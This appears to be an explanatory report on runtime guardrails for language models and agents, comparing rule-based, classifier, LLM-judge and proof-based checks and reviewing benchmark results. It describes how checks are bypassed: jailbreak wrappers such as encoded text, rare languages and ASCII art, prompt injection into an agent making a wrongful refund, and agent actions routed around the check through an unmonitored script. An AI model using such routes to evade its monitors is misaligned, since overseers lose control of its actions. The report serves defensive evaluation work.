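# Evaluating runtime guardrails for large language models: cost, coverage, bypass resistance and auditability

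## What a runtime guardrail is and how the three designs reach a decision

A runtime guardrail is a check that sits outside a large language model and decides, while the system runs, whether a prompt, an answer or an action may pass. When something fails the check, the guardrail blocks it, changes it or hands it to a person. Companies use guardrails to keep chatbots from giving out dangerous instructions or private data. They also use them to check agents, which are language models that act by calling software tools, for example to send an email, edit a file or pay out money. A policy defines what is allowed, and it may be written in ordinary language or a formal one.

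Because a guardrail sits outside the model, it doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which does change the weights. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. It counts an attack on a guarded system as successful only if the guardrail lets the exchange through and the model still produces the harmful content. An attacker must therefore get past both defences, but they need not fail independently, since a well-disguised prompt may get past both. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

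Written instructions to the model, such as "never reveal confidential information", count as part of the model rather than the guardrail. They are easy to add, but Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that nothing guarantees the agent will comply. Their system, FORGE, treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and does all the enforcement outside it.

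### Where the check stands

A guardrail can check prompts before they reach the model, answers after the model produces them, or an agent's proposed actions before its tools carry them out. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, calls these input, output and tool guardrails. It warns that when several agents pass work along a chain, the input guardrail runs only for the first agent and the output guardrail only for the agent that writes the final answer, so neither would check a payment made by an agent in the middle. OpenAI recommends putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

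An input check can finish before the model starts or run alongside it. Running them together saves time, but the model may begin work on a request that the check then rejects. Wang and colleagues also describe guardrails that run during the model's own computation and examine its internal features, which customers of a closed model usually can't access. In OpenAI's scheme, human approval is a separate control that pauses the run until a person accepts or rejects the action.

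Unlike a chatbot, whose harm lies in its text, an agent usually does harm through the effects of its tool calls, and the same call can be right or wrong depending on what came before it. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of an outgoing email, which is safe if its contents depend only on a public document but unsafe if they depend on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, accordingly defines a guardrail as a mechanism that inspects an action before the agent takes it and can stop it, alter it or refer it for further review.

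### One refund, followed through each design

There are three main designs. A rule-based guardrail applies hand-written conditions. A classifier-based filter uses a trained model to score or label text. An LLM judge is a classifier-based filter that uses a general language model prompted by the operator. Proof-based enforcement applies a formal policy and adds a machine-checked proof about the policy or the program that applies it.

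Suppose a shop's customer-service agent may refund up to $500 once the customer has confirmed. A customer wants to return a $45 lamp from a $450 order. The agent asks whether it should refund $45 to the customer's card, and the customer replies "yes, please". The agent then prepares a refund of $450, which should not go through. The agent may have picked up the order total by mistake, or it may have followed an instruction that someone planted in a text it read, an attack known as prompt injection.

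The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a rule for almost this situation, written in Cedar, a language for authorisation rules. The rule takes the user's identity, the tool's name and the call's arguments, and returns allow or deny. It allows the call if the user is a named employee and the amount is below 500. Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, and a matching prohibition overrides every permission. Our $450 refund is below the limit, so it passes.

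A rule enforces what its author wrote, which may differ from what the author meant. On the AWS page, for example, the plain-language requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the condition tests whether the amount is less than 500, so the guardrail would refuse a legitimate refund of exactly $500. That error only makes the guardrail slightly stricter than intended. The more serious gap in the lamp case is the missing condition to get confirmation before acting. Standard Cedar cannot express this condition because it considers one request at a time and gives the same answer to the same request whatever happened earlier (InfoQ, 2026), although this also makes its decisions easy to analyse. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes an extension called Dogwood, whose rules can also refer to the history of the session.

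Simpler checks are often enough for a shop. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), which examines the written policies of several kinds of agent, reports that simple argument validation, fixed formats or a hard-coded confirmation step can enforce many of the policies' requirements. A refund tool that displayed "$450" and waited for the customer to click would have stopped this refund, assuming the customer read the amount.

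A classifier-based filter takes in a message, an answer or a stretch of conversation and returns a label, or a score that the operator compares with a threshold. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) describes the specialised kind as small or moderately sized models trained for safety detection, with Llama Guard as the standard early example. If the shop installed a filter trained to recognise fraud, it would have very little to detect, because the customer is polite, the order is genuine and the call to the refund tool is routine, so the refund would pass again.

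A filter typically fails because it scores text by its resemblance to training examples, so it can miss harm in ordinary wording and flag harmless text in alarming wording. A customer's message saying "this is a scam, somebody used my card" may resemble the fraud examples more closely than a fraudster's message does. Lowering the threshold catches more of the missed harm but also blocks more harmless text. It would do little in the lamp example, where the fault is a mismatch between two amounts that a fraud filter is unlikely to have learned to compare.

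An LLM judge can apply a policy that the operator writes in ordinary words, including to cases that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that stands between a coding agent and its tools. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and returns a single yes or no on whether to block. It reviews the same material a second time only if the first answer is yes, and then writes out its reasoning before giving the final verdict. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the results that tools return, so the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve an action, and hostile text in a web page does not reach the judge directly. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

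Anthropic found that when its judge let a dangerous action through, it had usually identified the danger correctly but mistaken approval of something else for approval of that action. Those were coding tasks, but the lamp refund fits the pattern closely, since the customer did say "yes, please". The $45 figure was also in the agent's question, which a judge built to Anthropic's design would not receive. It would have the customer's request, a "yes" and a call for $450. Including the agent's messages would supply the missing figure, but also any misleading justification the agent had written. I expect most refund judge designs to face this trade-off eventually.

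Proof-based enforcement takes the question of consent away from interpretation, at least at the moment of decision. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built such a system in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The agent issues an ordinary tool call, and the surrounding software intercepts it and treats it as untrusted data. An adapter then takes a snapshot of the shop's database and derives the facts that the policy needs. Nothing the agent asserts counts as a fact. The checker combines these facts with the recorded history and applies a condition of this form:

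$$\text{allow} \iff \text{some permit holds} \;\land\; \text{every requirement holds} \;\land\; \text{no prohibition holds} \;\land\; \text{no error occurred}$$

The last term makes the system fail-closed: if a piece of evidence is missing or malformed, the checker denies the call.

Confirmation is one of the requirements. The software ties each request for confirmation to the action, its arguments, the state of the database and the details the customer saw. If the customer confirmed $45 and the agent calls for $450, the checker refuses the refund. It returns the rule that failed and a hint, so the agent can correct the amount or ask the customer again. Each confirmation works only once. The system reserves it before the payment starts, so an agent that gets no reply from the payment service cannot use the same "yes" to pay twice. The proof establishes that the checker allows a call only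 when the formal policy is satisfied. Lean verifies the proof when the developers build the policy, so no proving takes place during a refund.

A checker that tracks an agent's earlier actions can give different answers to the same request. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) shows this with an agent that runs commands on a computer. At first, the checker allows the agent to upload a status report to an outside site. After the agent copies a confidential inventory into the report, the checker refuses the identical upload command because the file now carries a "sensitive" label. Sistla and colleagues argue that LLM judges cannot offer a formal guarantee of this kind because they are probabilistic and are themselves open to prompt injection.

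This design usually fails because of errors outside the proof, either in the policy or in the facts given to the checker. For example, a customer's "yes, please" has to be converted into a record of consent to a particular refund. Sankar and colleagues say their proof does not cover that conversion. In one set of their experiments, a separate model call replaced the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect records. If such a step wrongly recorded the customer's reply as consent to a $450 refund, the checker would allow the refund without violating the theorem.

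### Where the designs run together

Real systems combine these parts. For example, the simple refund rule is written in Cedar, and AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* reports that Cedar's developers modelled the language in Lean and produced machine-checked proofs of safety and security properties of its components. Those proofs cover the engine, so they do not fix the mistake in the refund rule that affects a customer owed exactly $500.

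Rules can also rely on a language model for facts. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, a rule can ask a model a yes/no question, such as whether an outgoing email faithfully summarises a given document. The model's answer can only narrow what the fixed rules already permit, so an attacker who fools the model still cannot change the email's recipient. FORGE likewise lets policy authors call classifiers within formal rules. Anthropic's coding agent instead runs fixed permission rules first, then uses a judge for much of what remains.

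Language models also draft many of the policies. Sankar and colleagues used one to write candidate rules, then corrected them by hand. AWS offers a tool that can turn a sentence, such as one about refunds under $500, into a Cedar policy. Palumbo and colleagues, whose system has a similar feature, warn that the translation has no formal guarantee, so the model may drop a clause or add one that wasn't in the source. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the field's bottleneck. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into rules for tool calls, keeps the original policy sentence attached to each rule so that a reviewer can at least compare the two.

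It is therefore more useful to ask which component made a given decision, and on what evidence, than to rely on the product's label, which explains little.

### Four rates and four questions

Most evaluations report some of the following rates. The counts are invented, for a guardrail on the shop's refund agent.

| What the testers ran | Cases | What they counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
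| Harmful refund calls | 40 | Calls the guardrail flagged | 34 | Detection rate: 85% |
| Harmless refund calls | 160 | Calls the guardrail flagged | 8 | False-positive rate: 5% |
| Attack attempts on the whole system | 50 | Attempts that obtained a wrongful refund | 4 | Attack success rate: 8% |
| Legitimate tasks with the guardrail on | 100 | Tasks the agent completed | 88 | Benign task success: 88% |

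The detection rate, also called recall, and the false-positive rate describe the guardrail alone. Anthropic reports the complement of the detection rate, the share of dangerous actions that get through, which here would be 15%. The attack success rate and benign task success describe the guardrail and the agent together, and they can change independently of the first two measures. Suppose the guardrail missed 10 of the 50 attacks but the agent itself declined to act on 6 of them. Only 4 attacks would succeed, partly because of the model's training. For this reason, Wang and colleagues report the share of attacks that pass the guardrail separately from the share that reach their goal.

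Benign task success should be compared with the agent's success rate without the guardrail. If the agent completes 91 of the 100 tasks with the guardrail off and 88 with it on, the guardrail accounts for 3 of the 12 failures and the agent's own mistakes for the other 9. At a false-positive rate of 5% per call, and assuming the errors are independent, a task with 20 calls has a 64% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.95²⁰), but the task may still succeed. Anthropic's system returns the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way, so a false alarm may only cause a retry. These figures need to be read together, because a guardrail that blocked everything would have a perfect detection rate while the agent completed no refunds.

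Evaluators use such rates to assess four properties. Cost is the delay, expense and loss of legitimate work that the guardrail causes. Coverage is the share of possible harms, actions or policy clauses that it can examine at all. Bypass resistance is how well it holds up when attackers adapt to that particular defence. Auditability is whether someone can later establish from the system's records why it allowed or refused a given refund.

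## How filters are scored on labelled prompts, and whether the scores carry over

Testers measure a filter's detection rate and false-positive rate by running it on prompts labelled harmful or harmless and comparing its classifications with the labels. BELLS-O, an unusually broad test by Waibl and colleagues, covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Some are dedicated safety filters, and the rest are LLM judges such as GPT-5.2.

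### Building and running the test

Testers first choose which harms to cover. Waibl and colleagues chose 11 categories, from chemical and biological weapons to self-harm, privacy and academic cheating. Three of the categories match risks named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They rejected older lists because some had more than 50 categories, while others gave cyber attacks several entries and combined assault, drug offences and harassment into one. The choice affects the headline figure, which averages the results across categories. Each category has 100 prompts in the main set, so a filter that missed every request for help with plagiarism would lose the same nine points as one that missed every request for help with a biological weapon.

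For most categories, the team wrote 30 prompts, took 40 from public datasets and generated 30 with an uncensored model. They added 300 harmless prompts, for a total of 1,400. Two authors approved every prompt and left out anything borderline, so the false-positive rates describe only plainly innocent text. They give little evidence of how often filters block harmless messages that look suspicious, such as a customer writing "this is a scam, somebody used my card". A second set of 1,300 request-and-answer pairs tests filters that read the model's answers. A model generated all the answers, and one author checked 200 of the 1,000 harmful pairs by hand.

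Every system then has to run under the same set-up. Waibl and colleagues gave each dedicated filter its native input format and each judge the same short instruction to reply 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. A shared instruction doesn't show every judge at its best. With a longer, policy-style instruction, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the main set fell from 93.9% to 86.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 74.5% to 84.5%. Waibl and colleagues kept the short version because it favours nobody's categories, and they acknowledge that it understates Claude's accuracy. Dedicated filters can be just as sensitive to the prompt template. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran five of them with seven templates each. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B varied by one point, while Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to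 69.3%.

Testers must also decide what counts as a verdict. The open model gpt-oss-20b gave no readable verdict on 19.7% of the main set, mostly because it wrote a refusal instead of a 0 or 1. BELLS-O leaves such replies out of the rates, so the model's 61.9% detection rate covers only the prompts on which it gave a readable verdict. When a provider's own safety system cut a reply short, Waibl and colleagues counted that as a verdict of "harmful". This decision raises Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate on harmless prompts in jailbreak form from 3.5% to 14.4%.

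A filter that returns a score needs a threshold, and a filter that returns grades needs a rule for the middle grade. Qwen3Guard's middle grade is "controversial". In BELLS-O, the 8-billion-parameter version detects 94.9% of harmful requests if that grade counts as harmful and 82.3% if it counts as harmless. Even under the stricter rule, it flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts. But the test contains no borderline prompts, which are the ones a strict rule would be likely to flag wrongly, so an operator would have to measure the false alarm rate on its own traffic.

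Ideally, testers would vary a filter's threshold and report the full range of trade-offs between missed harmful prompts and false alarms. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses yes-or-no verdicts instead, because many commercial filters return no score and there is no clear evidence that the probabilities inside open models are calibrated estimates of harm.

### How much of a difference is noise

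A rate from a finite sample needs an interval around it. Waibl and colleagues use the 95% Wilson interval, a standard method that still works when a count is zero. For a filter with no false alarms on *n* harmless prompts, the upper end of the interval is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

With 300 prompts, a published false-alarm rate of 0.0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, or about one in every 80 harmless messages. Only testing more prompts would narrow this interval, and repeating the run doesn't help much. When the team ran nearly every content-moderation system five times, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.74 points.

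Comparing two filters calls for a different calculation, because both saw the same prompts and agreed on most of them. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If filter A caught *b* harmful prompts that B missed, and B caught *c* that A missed, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

Qwen3Guard detects significantly more harmful prompts than PolyGuard-Qwen but not than the small Mistral model ministral-3b, although both rivals average 92.9% detection, two points behind it. Qwen3Guard caught 34 prompts that PolyGuard-Qwen missed and missed 12 that PolyGuard-Qwen caught, which gives a test statistic of 9.6 and a p-value of 0.002. Against ministral-3b the counts were 46 and 25, which give 5.6 and 0.018. Waibl and colleagues tested ten pairs, so they divided the usual limit of 0.05 by ten and required a p-value below 0.005. The 1,100 harmful prompts were too few to separate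 Qwen3Guard from ministral-3b, which doesn't prove that the two filters are equally good.

### Results by task

BELLS-O keeps its tasks apart, and the order of the systems changes from one to the next. The table shows some of the leaders.

| Task | System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | Dedicated | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | Judge | 93.5% | 0.3% |
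| Harmful answers | ministral-3b | Judge | 96.1% | 6.9% |
| Harmful answers | Qwen3Guard-8B (strict) | Dedicated | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | Judge | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Dedicated | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Prompt injection | gpt-oss-120b | Judge | 69.2% | 2.6% |

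In content moderation, which means detecting plain harmful requests and answers, the best dedicated filters match the best judges and usually reply faster. This is a change from the project's 2025 predecessor, which found general models ahead of the commercial filters. However, only the best dedicated filters have caught up. Among the others, Llama Guard 4 detected 70.4% of harmful requests, and ShieldGemma-2B detected 18.3%.

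A filter with a good average can also miss many harmful requests in one category. GPT-5.2 detected 89.5% of harmful requests overall but only 66.6% of those about self-harm, which would matter a great deal to a counselling service. OpenAI's free moderation model caught 74.1% overall but only 38.0% in the category that includes scams and fraud, which our shop would care about most. Each category figure is based on about 100 prompts, so it could be off by roughly nine points either way, but these gaps are far larger than that.

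To test jailbreak detection, Waibl and colleagues wrapped 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests using 13 techniques, such as encoded text, role play and translation into rarely used languages. They also used a second in-house collection and two public ones. The dedicated detectors flag a median of 50.4% of harmless prompts in unusual wrapping, against 14.2% for judges. Lakera Guard catches the most attacks, but it flags four in five harmless prompts. The team concludes that these detectors respond more to the form of an attack than to the intention behind it.

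That conclusion depends on how the prompts are labelled. BELLS-O labels a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper harmless because it measures harmful intent, but a vendor could fairly reply that its product is meant to catch the wrapper. Hardly any of the shop's customers will ask about a delivery in encoded text, so blocking every message of that kind might turn away very few of them. A filter that blocks wrappers would reject many more legitimate requests at a coding assistant or a service for fiction writers, where ordinary users often send encoded strings and invented characters.

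The jailbreak sets also provide less information than their size suggests. The second in-house collection has 8,233 harmful prompts, but all of them are variations on ten requests. Waibl and colleagues estimate that this repetition reduces the information by a factor of about 53, to the equivalent of some 155 independent prompts, and they widen their detection intervals to account for it. The harmless prompts in that collection are all built around a single sentence, and the researchers give no interval for the false-positive rate on that set.

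Newer or larger judges mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. GPT-5.4, for example, flagged 12.5% of harmless prompts and detected 86.4% of attacks, while GPT-5.2 flagged 15.9% and detected 90.5%. Requests drawn as ASCII art defeated nearly every system, with a median detection rate of 11.6%. These rates come from fixed prompts, so they don't show how a filter performs against an attacker who adapts to it.

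PIGuard and Lakera Guard score well above every judge on prompt injection. The comparison is not quite fair, because the judges were prompted to decide whether a text was harmful, and a planted instruction may be harmless in itself. Most of the lead comes from one of the two datasets, which mixes English and German and contains many mild instructions. PIGuard detected 85.2% of the injections in that dataset and gpt-oss-120b detected 44.5%, compared with 99.0% and 93.9% in the other. Prompting the judges to look for injection might close much of the gap, but nobody tested that here.

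### What the rates mean in ordinary traffic

In BELLS-O's main set, 79% of the prompts are harmful. Hardly any service receives traffic like that. Suppose a service gets a million prompts, 100 of them harmful, and runs a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate:

$$\text{real alarms} = 0.95 \times 100 = 95$$

$$\text{false alarms} = 0.01 \times 999{,}900 = 9{,}999$$

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

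The filter's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is below 1%. On BELLS-O's mix of prompts, the same filter would raise about 1,045 real alarms and 3 false ones, a precision of 99.7%.

For half of the service's alarms to be real, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. A test with 300 harmless prompts is far too small to confirm that rate. By the Wilson formula above, confirming it would take roughly 40,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

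Low precision matters more for some services than for others. If the filter refuses every prompt it flags, 1% of harmless prompts are wrongly refused, which might be acceptable for a free chatbot. If staff read every alarm, they will go through about 106 messages for each harmful one, and they may well stop reading carefully. The usual remedy is a second automatic check on flagged prompts. If it cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, about 500 false and 90 real alarms would remain, raising the precision to 15%. That estimate is optimistic, because the harmless prompts that reach the second check are the ones the first check misclassified.

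The same arithmetic affects the F1 score, which many benchmarks use as their main measure. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it changes with the proportion of harmful prompts. Our filter would score 96.9% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but 1.9% on the service's traffic. The detection rate and the false-positive rate don't depend on that proportion, so they are better for estimating how a filter will perform in a real service, provided that the test prompts resemble the ones the service receives.

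### Filters that recognise the test

A filter can score well on test prompts for reasons unrelated to harm. In the first run of BELLS-O, ministral-3b scored about 97% and won by a wide margin. An uncensored Mistral model had generated the synthetic prompts, and Waibl and colleagues suspected that the text carried a statistical trace of its model family that a judge from the same family could detect. They had an unrelated model paraphrase the 380 synthetic harmful prompts. Ministral-3b's overall score dropped to 94%, and no other system's score changed materially.

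The repair may have left a similar problem elsewhere. Claude Haiku 4.5 had screened the synthetic prompts before the researchers made their final selection. When used as a judge, the same model detected 77.4% of the synthetic prompts but only 57.8% of the others. This was the widest gap of any system, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the second widest. The researchers say they can't rule out that the screening favoured prompts that Claude models detect easily.

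A better-known worry is contamination, where a filter's training data includes the test prompts or close copies of them. Public benchmarks are easy to download, so developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. To check how filters handle unfamiliar prompts, Young ran ten dedicated filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best of the ten overall, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones.

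The fall is alarming but hard to interpret, because the figures are accuracies over harmful and harmless prompts together, and the two sets have different mixes. By Young's totals, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, against 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that rarely flags anything will therefore score much higher on the public set than on the new one, even if its behaviour hasn't changed. This seems to be the case for Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B. Young reports that its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but his totals imply that it detected about 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and somewhere between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its detection rate may not have fallen at all.

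Qwen3Guard's score still falls after this correction. The same calculation puts its detection rate at about 90% on public prompts and about a third on new ones. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is around eight points, far too small to explain the difference.

Contamination is one possible explanation, though Young says he can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in kind, since many hide their purpose in a professional setting. In one example, a self-described vendor asks how to get into a client's supplier database. A filter that sees only this sentence has very little information to judge it by, and some operators would want it to let the question through. Young also wrote the prompts to test styles of attack that he expected to work.

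BELLS-O helps separate the effect of new wording from that of disguise, because it includes 300 newly written, openly harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B detected 91.0% of these and 97.9% of the prompts from public datasets. All 24 systems did better on the public prompts, though part of that may come from the child-safety category, which is easy for most filters and is absent from the new prompts. New wording without disguise therefore lowered Qwen3Guard's detection rate by about seven points. This suggests that most of the drop Young measured is more likely due to disguise than to memorised test prompts. That is still a problem for operators, because people who want to misuse a system have good reason to disguise their requests.

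I don't think Young's results support his recommendation to choose filters by how little their scores drop on new prompts. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% on public prompts to 49.7% on new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B dropped 37.9 points, from 84.8% to 46.9%, yet scored nearly the same as the 5B model on new prompts. A filter that scores poorly on public prompts has less room to drop. The 5B model also answered the prompt as a chatbot would in 11.1% of its responses, sometimes producing the material it was supposed to block.

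### Other domains and languages

General benchmarks mostly test for harms that any public service would want to stop, but a bank, school or personnel department also has its own rules. To cover these, Kang and colleagues built GuardSet-X, a dataset of more than 100,000 examples. They extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. Models then wrote examples that break a given rule, and rewrote each one to comply with the rule while keeping the topic. Because each harmful example has a harmless counterpart, a filter cannot easily score well by reacting to alarming words.

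None of the 19 guardrails performed well in every domain. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B detected 86.0% of violations in finance and 54.6% in code generation. Llama Guard 4 detected 75.9% in cybersecurity but 3.4% of the examples based on the GDPR, Europe's data-protection law. Scores can also differ widely within a domain. For rules based on Instagram's policies, the average F1 score across guardrails was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity.

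F1 scores also need careful reading here, because half of the examples are harmful and a filter that flagged everything would score 66.7%. Llama Guard 4 beats that only in cybersecurity. Kang and colleagues also report that the 1-billion-parameter version of LlamaGuard 3 outscored the 8-billion version on average, 0.485 to 0.423, and take this as a sign that larger filters aren't always better. But the small model flagged about half of the harmful examples in every domain, and about half of its alarms were false, which is what random guessing would achieve. The larger model flagged fewer examples and missed many harmful ones, which lowered its F1 score.

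A filter can score very low because it has no category for the harm. A comparison table in White Circle's *CircleGuardBench* (2025) shows that OpenAI's moderation service has no category for privacy violations, defamation or intellectual property, while Llama Guard has all three. Retuning the threshold won't fix a missing category, so the operator needs another filter or a judge that can apply a written policy.

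Most test prompts are in English, and most of the policies behind them are Western, as Kang and colleagues say of their own collection. BELLS-O's content-moderation prompts are almost all in English. Its jailbreak tests include harmful requests translated into rarely used languages, of which the median dedicated detector caught 16.6% and the median judge caught 80.2%. GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets assembled by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, has tests in French, German, Italian and Spanish, according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*.

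An operator can translate the written policy that a judge follows, but the judge may still apply it differently in each language. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes how Mozilla.ai tried this for chatbots that advise refugees. Native speakers first scored model answers to 120 pairs of scenarios in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish and Pashto. The team turned the recurring failures into guardrail policies in English and Farsi, and found that guardrails often gave different scores under the same policy in the two languages. Mozilla.ai's earlier write-up, *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, also reports problems with the guardrails' reasoning and consistency.

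The refugee project also exposed a limit that applies in any language. A filter that has only the text can't check whether an aid organisation exists or a law is still in force, and the guardrails often approved answers they couldn't check. Mozilla.ai then gave some judges access to tools such as web search and had 35 people compare the two versions at a workshop. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time, but in one case a search turned up a factual error and the verdict changed from a pass to borderline. Agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are accurate, since two judges can approve the same false statement.

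Filters trained on conversations may also be of little use when the harm lies in a tool call. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested open filters on two tasks outside their training. Some showed promise in detecting planted instructions, but there were critical gaps in protecting function calls, which an agent would use to issue our shop's refund.

### Composite scores and vendors' own benchmarks

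An operator who has to pick one filter would like a single score to compare. CircleGuardBench, which covers 17 harm categories, offers an "integral score" that multiplies a filter's F1 scores together, then lowers the result for errors during the test and for slowness. The time factor is 1 for the fastest filter and falls to 0.7 for the slowest acceptable one. White Circle argues that a filter with a perfect record is no use in production if users won't wait for it, and that a benchmark should reward what teams need. The argument has some merit, because a table sorted by accuracy alone can lead people to pick a system they can't run.

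White Circle chose how its composite score weighs speed against accuracy. With a single F1 score and no errors, a slow filter with a perfect F1 gets 0.70, and the fastest filter scores higher with an F1 of just 0.71. That weighting may suit a live chat, but it makes no sense for a shop that checks refunds overnight. Waibl and colleagues report detection, false alarms, delay and price separately because the best choice depends on how long a particular service can wait. A composite could still be useful if the operator set the weights.

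CircleGuardBench also shows how cleaning a dataset can make it easier. White Circle had three language models review each response and removed the responses they disagreed on. This gets rid of wrong labels but tends to remove the cases that are hard to judge as well.

White Circle, which sells moderation tools, released the benchmark with two of its own models. It reports that they beat ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on every key measure. Guardrails AI likewise names its own product the top performer for jailbreak detection in its *AI Guardrails Index*, which covers six kinds of risk. The February 2025 announcement also reports top results across several other tests.

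Vendors have a reasonable case for running benchmarks because they have the money, see what customers worry about, and can test products that outsiders struggle to reach. Waibl and colleagues could not get access to two commercial guardrails, and found that some free tiers allow fewer calls than one pass through their test requires. *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* presents Guardrails AI's published dataset and code as a guarantee that others can reproduce the results. They can, which rules out invented numbers. The more likely problem is that a company tests the risks it built its product for, with prompts that resemble its training data, and rerunning the code would reproduce that advantage.

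IBM Research reports that its Granite Guardian models hold six of the top ten places on GuardBench, which it had no part in building. This is better evidence than a first place on a developer's own leaderboard. But most of GuardBench's 40 datasets were already public, so filters may have been trained on them, and Waibl and colleagues note that the benchmark predates the current generation of filters.

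The same filter can get very different results from different testers, as the detection rates below show.

| Filter | Waibl and colleagues, harmful requests | Young, all harmful prompts | Kang and colleagues, lowest and highest domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 94.9% | 82.0% | not tested |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 77.1% | not tested |
| WildGuard | 92.5% | 78.0% | 50.3% to 90.2% |
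| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 87.6% | 44.8% | not tested |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | not tested | 3.4% to 75.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 18.3% | 44.9% | 0.0% to 40.0% |

Harder prompts explain much of the difference, but probably not all of it. Most filters did worse on Young's prompts, but ShieldGemma-2B did better, most likely because it is sensitive to the template.

A filter's scores on the same test can change within months. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run from about six months earlier and found that most detection rates had moved by less than two points. But Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on harmless requests had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because the vendor updated the product, and GPT-5.2's detection rate had dropped by 4.3 points for reasons the team couldn't identify. Another filter, ThinkGuard, gained nine points, mainly because the testers had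 changed how their software parsed its replies.

According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai's open-source guardrail library records how each score was produced, including the dataset revision, and treats two scores as comparable only if those records match. By that rule, no two columns in the table above could be compared.

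## Which actions and policy clauses a guardrail can examine

A guardrail's detection rate describes only the cases that testers ran through it. In service, some of an agent's actions may never reach the check, and some clauses of the written policy may have no rule behind them. Two fractions describe these gaps:

$$\text{action coverage} = \frac{\text{consequential actions that pass through the check}}{\text{all consequential actions the agent takes}}$$

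$$\text{policy coverage} = \frac{\text{clauses the guardrail can check}}{\text{all clauses in the written policy}}$$

Suppose the shop's agent takes 200 actions in a week that move money or customer data. It takes 170 of them through the refund and email tools, which the guardrail examines. The other 30 are store credits, which it grants by running a script that writes directly to the database, where the guardrail can't examine them. Action coverage is 170/200, or 85%. If wrongful actions were equally common in both groups, a guardrail that detects 85% of the wrongful actions it examines would catch about 72% of all wrongful actions (0.85 × 0.85). An attacker who knew about the script would use only the script, and the guardrail would then catch none of the attacker's actions.

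Suppose too that the refund policy has ten clauses and the guardrail has rules for six of them, including the $500 limit and the need for confirmation. Policy coverage is then 60%. The other four clauses include instructions to be courteous and to make exceptions in deserving cases. The percentage gives every clause the same weight, so a list of the uncovered clauses is more useful to the shop.

### Actions that go round the check

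Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, measure action coverage on running agent systems. They list 15 paths from an agent's decision to its effect. For example, the agent may call a remote tool server, start another program, open its own network connection or leave a job with the computer's scheduler. They work out which of these paths a check covers from each position where operators commonly put one. These positions include the gateway, which is a server that relays tool calls, the harness, which is the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, and the kernel, which is the core of the operating system.

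| Where the check stands | Paths it always covers, of 15 | What it can base a decision on |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tool calls | 1 | The full contents of the call |
| Gateway for remote and local tool calls | 3 | The full contents of the call |
| Inside the harness | 5 | The call's arguments, and in some designs the tool's name and the session |
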